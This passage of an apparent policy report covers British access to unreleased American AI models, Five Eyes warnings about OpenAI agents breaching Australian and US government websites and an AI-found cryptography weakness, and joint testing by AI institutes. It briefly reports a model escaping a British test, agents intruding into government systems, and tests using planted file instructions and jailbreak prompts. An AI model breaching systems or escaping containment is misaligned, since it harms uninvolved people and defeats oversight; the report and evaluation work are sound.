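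AISI's early access to Astra could be consistent with this policy. If American agencies tested Astra first and AISI second, both before the launch, the policy worked as described. In that case, AISI had already been subject to the rule for some time, and the September request revealed an existing arrangement.

The reports don't make clear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected it with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the companies had launched those on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. Either ONCD made its request earlier, to delay British testing of those three, or it had later models in mind.

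The next day, a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately, and that AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Earlier reports had not mentioned Google. President Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing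 of AI models*). On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

Much of this story still depends on unnamed sources.

| Claim | Best public evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations | Anthropic's announcement |
| AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 | The Financial Times' sources, then AISI's director |
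| ONCD asked the companies to hold models back | Two unnamed sources in Politico, then an unnamed British official |
| Anthropic complied | Politico's reporting, without comment from Anthropic |
| Washington withdrew the request | The Telegraph's reporting |
| AISI will have early access again | Narayan, on the record |

Some later accounts also changed the order of events. Butcher wrote that the White House's request prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, and so did the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). But Anthropic released that model 23 days before anyone reported a request. ONCD may have asked privately in August, or the two writers may have merged two separate events. The order matters to Britain because, if Anthropic acted before anyone asked, a White House promise to stop asking won't necessarily restore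 its access.

For the same reason, it's hard to say how long the restriction lasted. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Neither government has published a start or end date.

### How much time would be left for British tests

Under Executive Order 14409, the US government may have a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to trusted partners. Nobody outside the process knows whether AISI is a trusted partner. If it is, and the US government uses all 30 days on a model that is ready on 1 March, AISI would start on 31 March. The order sets no minimum length for the partner phase, so AISI's time before the public release would depend entirely on when the developer wants to release the model.

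| Public release | AISI's time if the US tests first | AISI's time if both start on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | None | 30 days |
| 7 April | 7 days | 37 days |
| 14 April | 14 days | 44 days |
| 30 April | 30 days | 60 days |

A developer that gives AISI two weeks after a full American review has to wait more than six weeks before selling a finished model, and few will want to. Even a 30-day review alone can last longer than the gap between one company's releases. Anthropic, for example, launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

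The developer also needs time to act on what AISI finds. If training and testing a better filter takes a week, then in the 14 April case AISI has only seven days to find a problem that the developer can still fix before launch. The fix might also require a second American review, because the NSA would have tested a different version. If both governments start on 1 March, the developer can address both sets of findings in one round of repairs.

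A short test is more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Mythos Preview completed AISI's network attack in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a team with time for only three attempts would have had about a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing it fail every time, and might have reported that the model couldn't do it. With ten attempts, that chance falls to about 3%.

If AISI isn't a trusted partner, the sequential system gives it no time with a model before its public release, however long the partner phase lasts. The White House seems to have considerable influence over who qualifies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

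### The case for testing in America first

Officially, the US made the request because it wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. This is a reasonable aim, because a model with strong hacking abilities may find unknown flaws in American power stations or military networks, and American agencies want to repair them before more people can use the model. Each additional tester also increases the risk of a leak. Officials could have cited AISI's July accident as an example, in which a model got out of a British test and acted against people who had nothing to do with it, but those quoted in the press didn't mention it.

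But keeping the model from AISI does little to secure American systems. AISI doesn't attack them, and it can test a model on the developer's own servers, so the weights needn't go to Britain. If officials worry about containment, they could ask AISI to run its tests without internet access. They could also let it test safeguards immediately and delay only its access to the version without safeguards, which could do the most damage if it escaped.

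The US also goes without useful information while AISI has to wait. AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, as Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out after the Mythos 5.1 report. A British team came close to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Findings like that are most useful to American officials while they are still reviewing the model, but under the sequential system they would get them only after they had finished.

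Britain has its own reasons to want early access. Its banks, hospitals and government departments run much of the same software as American ones. In April Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026) described urgent talks between the Bank of England, other financial authorities and the National Cyber Security Centre about weaknesses in critical IT systems that Mythos Preview had exposed. Officials can prepare better for a model their own testers have already used. Early access also lets AISI get a developer to fix weaknesses in its safeguards before the model launches and attackers can exploit them.

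Some people in Washington think the issue goes beyond security. Kommersant reported that Trump had objected to "globalist" organisations interfering in the development of American models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects this attitude to last. He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led group of institutes that depends on early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

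The October reversal is weak evidence against McBride. An administration determined to shut AISI out wouldn't have given way in under three weeks, but the White House gave no public reason for changing its mind, so nobody can tell whether it accepted the British argument or just did Narayan a favour.

### Why Britain couldn't insist

AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, although Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

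This worked well while developers wanted AISI's help and Washington had no objection. Developers got free testing from people they would have struggled to hire, and some political credit for cooperating. But the US government buys AI systems and can restrict their export, as it did in June, so developers have more to fear from refusing ONCD than from disappointing AISI. The British government can't do much to a company that complies with ONCD. It didn't publicly criticise Anthropic over Mythos 5.1. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said only that AISI continued to work closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic".

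Google DeepMind may be a partial exception. Google is American, but DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, so Britain has more influence over it than over Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Ways to protect British access

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, argues that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Parliament could, for example, ban companies from selling a frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it. That would deal with a developer that simply didn't want to cooperate.

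A legal requirement to submit models for testing would help less if the White House opposed the testing. If British law required OpenAI to submit a model and the White House asked it not to, OpenAI could obey both by not selling the model in Britain. British businesses would lose the product and AISI still wouldn't have tested it. A rule about sales also wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering to anyone in Britain. Parliament could try to require access to models that aren't for sale there, but it would have trouble enforcing this against a company whose staff and computers are in the United States.

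As described in the press, neither of two proposals before Parliament in autumn 2026 would give AISI a right to test American models before release. Narayan planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would make operators of critical infrastructure report more AI-related breaches. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain.

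Britain has also been looking for other partners. AISI agreed in May 2026 to work more closely with Australia's institute, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June, both of which appear on UK AISI's list of announcements. On 13 October, two days after The Telegraph reported the American reversal, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that dates from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out what they agreed:

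- They will work on compatible security standards, so that each country can recognise good practice in the other.
- They will share more information about AI risks, using Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports.
- Their institutes will regularly compare notes on new capabilities, risks and test methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The announcement uses the cautious word "explore" and contains no promise of access to any model. Canada can't provide that access, because the leading frontier developers are mostly American. If the US government had asked developers to withhold models from both institutes, the institutes would have had no more models to test together than AISI had alone.

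The partnership could still help the institutes share the work of testing models that anyone can already use, including open Chinese ones, which they can do without anyone's permission. Developers would also find it harder to ignore a joint request for access than one from Britain alone, especially if the governments agreed to accept a single test. A developer might prefer one pooled evaluation to separate requests from Britain, Canada, Australia and Germany.

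AISI can also influence American tests that it doesn't run. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that evaluators in the US and several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free software for building and running tests. They would like AISI to rely less on privileged access by helping private British testing firms grow and leading research on subjects such as how to verify what an AI system has done. These are good uses of a skilled institute, but the British government would still need another way to find out what upcoming models can do.

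Simultaneous access is the most direct remedy for that. The institutes managed it in 2024 without a new law or treaty. The Americans would keep their full 30 days and their classified benchmark, and AISI could agree not to publish or pass on anything until American agencies had made the fixes they needed. The main drawback is that one more group of people would know about an unreleased model a few weeks sooner.

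Britain should want any promise of simultaneous access in writing, because an informal one would be as easy to withdraw as the old arrangement. The existing memoranda aren't enough. The 2024 memorandum was between Britain's technology department and the Commerce Department, but the September 2026 request came from ONCD, which is part of the White House. The technology memorandum of September 2025 promised closer work between CAISI and AISI, but officials still restricted AISI's access a year later.

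A better protocol would include ONCD and the NSA. It would name AISI as a trusted partner, let it start testing on the same day as the Americans, and exempt its testers from any future order like the one in June. Washington could still hold back a model in an emergency, for perhaps seven days, if it told a named British official why. A president could abandon the protocol at any time, but developers would at least know that giving a model to AISI was official American policy and wouldn't have to guess whether the White House would punish them for it.

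## Warnings shared among intelligence allies in late 2026

Despite the quarrel over AISI's access to models, by early December 2026 American officials had told the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of British intelligence, about a weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet. This was one of the most sensitive AI findings of the year, and they shared it through a partnership that dates from the 1940s.

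### How the Five Eyes share information

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of a secret 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States to share signals intelligence, meaning information from intercepted communications. Canada joined within a few years, and Australia and New Zealand joined in 1956. The agreement covers code-breaking as well as interception, and one side can withhold work only if the other agrees. The partners have therefore been telling one another about weak ciphers for eighty years.

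The members are the NSA and its counterparts: GCHQ in Britain, the Communications Security Establishment in Canada, the Australian Signals Directorate, and New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau. They run secure networks between them and post staff in one another's offices. A recipient normally needs permission from the country that supplied a secret before publishing it or passing it to anyone else.

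Outside the United States, each of these agencies contains its country's cyber defence centre. The NCSC, for example, is part of GCHQ, so a classified warning from the NSA can quickly reach the people who write Britain's public security advice. The United States divides this work between the NSA and CISA, a civilian agency.

The partners also issue joint advisories, public documents that one agency usually drafts and others sign. In October 2026 the NSA, the FBI and others issued one about hackers linked to the Chinese government. NCSC's *UK and allies expose spyware used by Iranian state actors* announced similar advice for dissidents, activists and journalists. Anyone can use an advisory, including a hospital with no cleared staff, but attackers can read it too, so agencies use the secret channel when describing a weakness would help someone exploit it.

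### Joint guidance on AI

Members of the Five Eyes have published several pieces of joint guidance on AI. The main ones from 2025 and 2026 cover data, industrial equipment and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

In May 2025, American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies issued guidance on protecting the data that organisations use to train and run AI. They asked operators to record where data came from, restrict who can change it, and use digital signatures to detect tampering. Without these safeguards, someone who slipped false records into a bank's training data could teach its fraud detector to ignore a particular kind of fraud.

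In December 2025 the Five Eyes countries, with Germany and the Netherlands, published guidance on using AI in the computers that control power stations, water plants and other physical equipment. They advised operators to have a clear reason for using AI there, keep a person responsible for safety, and make sure the plant can run without AI.

The guidance on agents followed in spring 2026. It told organisations to give an agent only the permissions it needs, start it on low-risk tasks, and require human approval for actions that are hard to undo.

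This advice is sensible but not legally binding, and most of it is for organisations that use AI. It is of little help to a developer that finds its own agent has broken into a foreign government's website, which happened to OpenAI in August 2026.

### OpenAI's agents and the Australian websites

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal run by Services Australia, which administers the country's Medicare health scheme, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system*. The agent was researching public spending on medicines for internal work at OpenAI. The portal held private information, but the agent didn't reach anyone's medical records.

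OpenAI discovered the Australian intrusion in mid-August, about two months after it happened, while reviewing earlier training and testing for other incidents. The review followed its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company notified Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion and about four weeks after discovering it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company's only notice was an email to a generic government inbox.

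Albanese made the incident public on 23 September. By then, Australia was checking whether the agents had breached other government systems, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The delay is hard to defend, because a two-line warning in August would have let Services Australia save its logs and look for the weakness while OpenAI kept investigating.

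OpenAI named three other Australian bodies whose sites its models had accessed: the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It considered the access to the institute's site too minor to meet its disclosure standard because it resembled ordinary public use. The company also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. Days later it disclosed a further breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

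The effects in the United States were milder. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its models had taken public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and from the Census Bureau. It found no sign that they had used the commission's credentials, reached private data or changed anything, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. OpenAI's agents had also tried and failed to break into the Education Department's website. Former officials had warned in August that this could happen to government systems, as DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*.

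Australia responded mainly through its parliament. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October and described new internal controls. By then OpenAI had cut its research environments off from the live internet. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* that Australia backed 18 recommendations on AI safety in November.

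The Five Eyes partnership seems to have played no part in warning Australia. According to press reports of OpenAI's and Albanese's accounts, OpenAI told Services Australia directly. It's unclear whether any American agency knew before 10 September. If none did, the NSA had nothing to pass on to Canberra.

A developer could avoid a repeat fairly easily. The Australian Signals Directorate runs a 24-hour cyber security hotline, which OpenAI could have called the day it found the intrusion. A legal deadline for reporting incidents, like the one in the European Union's AI rules, would have made that call harder to put off.

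### The weakness in current cryptography

The second warning began with a finding that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to Washington. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies announced that tests of their unreleased models had exposed flaws in some of the cryptographic methods now used online. Each company made its discovery independently. Because the flaws are mathematical, a software update can't repair them, and organisations have to replace the affected methods.

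Much of today's encryption relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and extremely slow in reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product can be impractical. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to calculate, could do some of these reverse calculations quickly. NIST has therefore published "post-quantum" standards that rely on different mathematics, and governments had already asked organisations to adopt them over several years. The companies' findings don't affect those standards but are a reason to adopt them sooner.

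The companies notified the US government "promptly" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods or the dates of their discoveries.

On 2 December ONCD, the NSA and CISA announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Its guidance told them to find and remove several older kinds of encryption, including some that many websites use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight large technology companies backed the call. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" (quoted in Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over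 Quantum Encryption Threat*).

Britain confirmed the finding the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He said the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He wouldn't name the algorithms, and referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had found the weakness and why the details were secret. The prime minister's office also endorsed the American assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

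Whitehouse expected the threat to remain a matter for national security agencies and saw no reason for people to worry about their bank accounts. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which organisations must move their highest-priority systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, plan to move all their own systems by the middle of 2027. Two companies can replace their encryption much faster than a whole country can, but the difference could reasonably leave a British bank unsure which date to follow.

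### What the public could work out

The timing of the warning caused confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Many people assumed the NSA was talking about that work until Whitehouse told them otherwise. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

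*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), collected the clues outsiders were working from. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that both main types of current web encryption were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the methods the NSA had flagged and inferred that the discovery might be a way to use ordinary computers to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, one of those two types. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", but pointed out that cryptographers use this word differently from most people.

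Cryptographers call a method broken when someone finds an attack much faster than the best one its designers allowed for, even if nobody could carry it out. The best published attack on a 256-bit curve using ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new attack took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If a later improvement cut the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would finish in two weeks. Both of these attacks are hypothetical, but they show how officials could honestly call a finding serious while denying any immediate threat, and why an agency might want people to start replacing the method before a further improvement arrives.

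NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, posted a short statement late on 3 December. The agency expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones, but named no algorithms. To Soghoian, the statement didn't seem to address the private discoveries at all. He understood that the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret, and he feared that everyone else would rush a costly upgrade without knowing which systems to fix first.

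### Speed, and who was left out

| | OpenAI's agents in Australia | Weakness in cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | OpenAI, while reviewing past tests | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| First government told | Australia, by email | The United States |
| Time from discovery to that warning | About four weeks | Undisclosed, but "promptly" according to the companies |
| How an ally learned of it | From the company | From its American intelligence partner |
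| Who made it public | Australia's prime minister | ONCD, the NSA and CISA |
| Reported role of a civilian AI regulator or testing institute | None | None |

The cryptography warning appears to have been faster, but outsiders can't measure how fast it was. The NCSC's confirmation came a day after the American announcement, and the classified briefing could have taken place weeks earlier. The intelligence route was clearly better at reaching the right people. Britain's warning went to specialists who could judge it and store it securely, while Australia's went to a shared inbox.

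The NSA trusted GCHQ enough to describe a weakness in encryption used across the internet because it already knew who there would see the information and what would happen if they leaked it. Agreeing such terms with a new partner would have taken much longer. The NCSC's confirmation also helped the public, since many cryptographers distrust the NSA, which Soghoian describes as an agency that much of their community sees as malicious. However, the NCSC got its information from the NSA, so its confirmation is weaker evidence than an independent discovery would have been.

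The partnership has only five members, but people use the same encryption almost everywhere. Germany, Japan and Brazil also have banks and power companies to protect, yet there is no public sign that Washington briefed any of them before 2 December. Canada, Australia and New Zealand probably got a briefing, but their governments would have to confirm it. China was never likely to get one, even through the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing had agreed on in September.

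Officials had good reason to keep the attack itself secret, but they could have told more governments which systems to replace first. The NSA's public list of methods to remove already provides some of this guidance, though it mixes methods that may be newly vulnerable with others listed only because the agency doesn't approve them for government use.

Civilian AI bodies had no reported part in either case. CISA and NIST are civilian, but they acted as a cyber defence agency and a standards body. It isn't obvious that an AI regulator could have improved the cryptography warning, which needed cryptographers. The absence of AI bodies matters more after the warning, because Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and someone should test those safeguards. CAISI and AISI do that kind of work, but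 they can't test for a weakness that nobody has told them about, so at least a few of their cleared staff need to know what the models found.

### When an agency would rather keep a weakness secret

The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. A flaw in widely used software or cryptography matters to both jobs, because the NSA can either help everyone fix it or exploit it to spy on adversaries who haven't.

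The US government settles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means agencies' competing interests. The process drew public attention in 2014, after Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in common encryption software, and had used it. The NSA denied this. The White House published a full charter for the process in 2017.

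Under the charter, an agency that learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and any with an interest have five business days to respond. If they disagree, the question goes to a board from ten departments and offices, including Commerce, State, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government normally tells the manufacturer within seven business days. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it must reconsider every year.

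The board weighs how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is for spying, and how likely someone else is to find it. It can also choose an option between disclosing the flaw and withholding it, such as warning American and allied governments in secret or publishing a way to reduce the risk without describing the flaw.

Keeping a software flaw secret can hurt allies badly. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before hackers stole its attack tool and published it in 2017. Microsoft had released a fix by then, but many organisations hadn't installed it. The WannaCry attack, which used the tool, disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England.

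The 2026 discoveries don't fit this process well. Soghoian thinks it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The charter gives some support to the opposite view, because it makes the NSA responsible for submitting flaws in any "cryptographic function" it has approved, but that phrase may refer only to faulty hardware and software. The process also governs what agencies do with their own knowledge, so it couldn't stop Anthropic or OpenAI from publishing. Officials had to persuade them instead.

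Nobody without a clearance can say whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. If it did, it let the rest of the world plan too slow a migration to safer encryption. Even if it didn't, it may benefit from the secrecy now. An intelligence service that has recorded encrypted messages for years could use a practical attack to read them, even after their senders have switched to safer encryption.

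Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, which makes it harder to justify keeping such a discovery secret for use in spying. That strategy works only while nobody else can find the same weakness, and the companies warned that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. If freely available models trail the best closed ones in mathematics by only months, as they do in hacking, a secret that once might have lasted a decade could last less than a year.

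Allies have little say in these decisions. Under the charter, American officials consider how disclosing a flaw might affect international relations, but no foreign government has a seat or a right to object. The charter also allows agreements with foreign partners to limit what the United States discloses. GCHQ has its own equities process, but exempts flaws that a partner has already reviewed and shared with it. If the NSA sends GCHQ a flaw that the American board has decided to keep secret, Britain can also keep it secret without weighing the risk to its own hospitals.

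## The international network of AI testing institutes

The civilian testing institutes, which had no reported part in either warning, coordinate separately through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Testing bodies from ten governments belong to the Network, which compares ways of testing AI models. It has no legal powers, and its members have done most of their joint work on public models with public test questions.

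### From San Francisco to San Diego

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to cooperate on AI safety science, and the US Commerce and State departments hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and they haven't changed since. The US institute was the Network's first chair.

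At the launch, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned against advancing AI as fast as possible "just because we can, without thinking of the consequences", TIME reported. Her department also had a commercial aim. It hoped to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation", according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. CAISI's current duty to resist burdensome foreign regulation is a blunter version of this Biden-era aim.

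The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) commits members to very little. It sets out plans for research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of poorer countries, but qualifies all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and does not require any institute to share any particular result.

The Network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, reported that Britain's institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" earlier that year and that the American institute had dropped the word in June. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the Network's new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development,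 but neither reason explains why "safety" was removed. The Network's stated purpose also changed, from helping governments understand the risks of AI and minimise harm in 2024 to building trust and supporting "confident adoption" in 2026.

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network. It says that CAISI takes part to advance technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". CAISI no longer chairs the Network, but it hosted the San Diego meeting and contributed its draft guidance on automated testing. The Network later based its own guidance on that draft.

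The new name describes the joint tests better than the old one, because even in 2024 the institutes ran them to compare methods, not to decide whether any model was safe.

| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leaders | US, Britain, Singapore | Singapore and Japan, with Britain for hacking | Singapore, with Britain for hacking |
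| Members involved | Three testers, with comments from others | Ten | Nine, without the US |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Unnamed |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud, data leaks and hacking by AI agents |

### How one model got three scores

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school maths problems. All three showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean.

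The teams swapped code and read the model's replies together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes had allowed replies of different lengths and used different software to pick out the final answer. If a length limit cuts off a reply before its last line, for example, the software marks the problem wrong even if the reasoning was correct. After the teams fixed these problems, the model's score in Singapore's test rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, so about six in ten of the errors Singapore first recorded came from the test's set-up, not the model's arithmetic.

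The gap was larger on a reading test, in which the model had to answer questions about a passage, including some whose answers weren't in the passage. The teams couldn't fix this gap because nobody had made a mistake.

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed instructions, reasoning before the answer, no examples | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
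| Britain | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |

Instructions matter partly because of how answers are scored. The formula combines precision, the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, with recall, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. Suppose the correct answer is "King Harold" and the model replies "It was King Harold of England". Two of its six words are right, so precision is 1/3, and it gave both required words, so recall is 1. The score is 2 × (1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 + 1), or 50%. If the tester had told the model to give only the name, it would have scored 100% with the same knowledge.

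If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80 on this test, the American result would trigger them and the other two wouldn't. All three scores are correct. The American score is closer to what a determined user could get out of the model, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. The determined user matters more for dangerous abilities, but a government that sees only the score can't tell which kind of user it reflects.

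### Translation and graders

For the second exercise, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages to test whether models' safeguards worked in those languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A separate AI model graded the replies, and people who knew each language then checked its grades.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that two models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

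The automated grader was a bigger problem, disagreeing with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15% of Telugu ones. Often a model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help anyway, and the grader had passed the reply because of the warning. The disagreement in Japanese was larger than the 11-point gap between the two models' averages, so grading errors mainly affecting one model could have reversed the ranking.

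Translation caused other problems. Machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly produced Mandarin. The Canadian team wrote its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the replies by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to test misuse stopped making sense. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's parent, one model switched to English and discussed the birthplace of the actress Reese Witherspoon.

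Britain led a smaller set of hacking tests on Mistral Large, using 40 public challenges and a private French set of 13,000 prompts. This time the institutes agreed on prompts and software before they started, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating the results as a verdict on whether a model was fit for release.

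### The 2025 test of AI agents

In the third exercise, the institutes gave models simulated tools and tasks to carry out with them. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the model had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

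Human reviewers passed about 46% of the larger model's runs and 23% of the smaller one's. These rates are far below those of the second exercise, but Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) caution in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the models and tasks were different. A low rate could also reflect either a dangerous agent or a clumsy one, because an agent failed if it helped a fraudster, refused an innocent request or couldn't work its tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out.

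Some of the failures were the testers' fault. They had translated about 1,000 tools as well as 1,200 tasks, and sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, so the tool didn't work. A simulated version of GitHub, the code-sharing site, rejected search terms that the real site accepts. In a few runs, the agent's output described the task as a simulation. Each language had only 156 tasks, run once per model, so a difference of two percentage points was equal to about three tasks.

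The institutes used two automated graders this time. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran 119 challenges on two open models, changing one setting at a time. Neither rewording the prompt nor removing individual tools made a significant difference. Making the replies more random lowered one model's performance but not the other's. In the 2024 reading test, though, differences in prompting were associated with a gap of more than nine points. Evaluators evidently can't assume they know which settings will matter, so they have to vary them and report what happens.

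Tests also need several attempts at each challenge, because the models solved about half of the challenges in the easier of the two sets on some attempts and failed them on others. Five attempts were enough to remove most of the uncertainty. Doubling the amount of text the models could process made almost no difference, but that finding is now outdated. The Network's later guidance refers evaluators to British research in which letting models process more text raised their success rates on hacking tasks.

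The United States took no part in the third exercise, although the testers used CAISI's published version of one set of challenges. In November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues) reported finding no later joint exercise. Two members, Singapore and South Korea, have continued testing without the others. According to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, they tested whether agents leak data during routine work, a weakness they had noticed in 2025.

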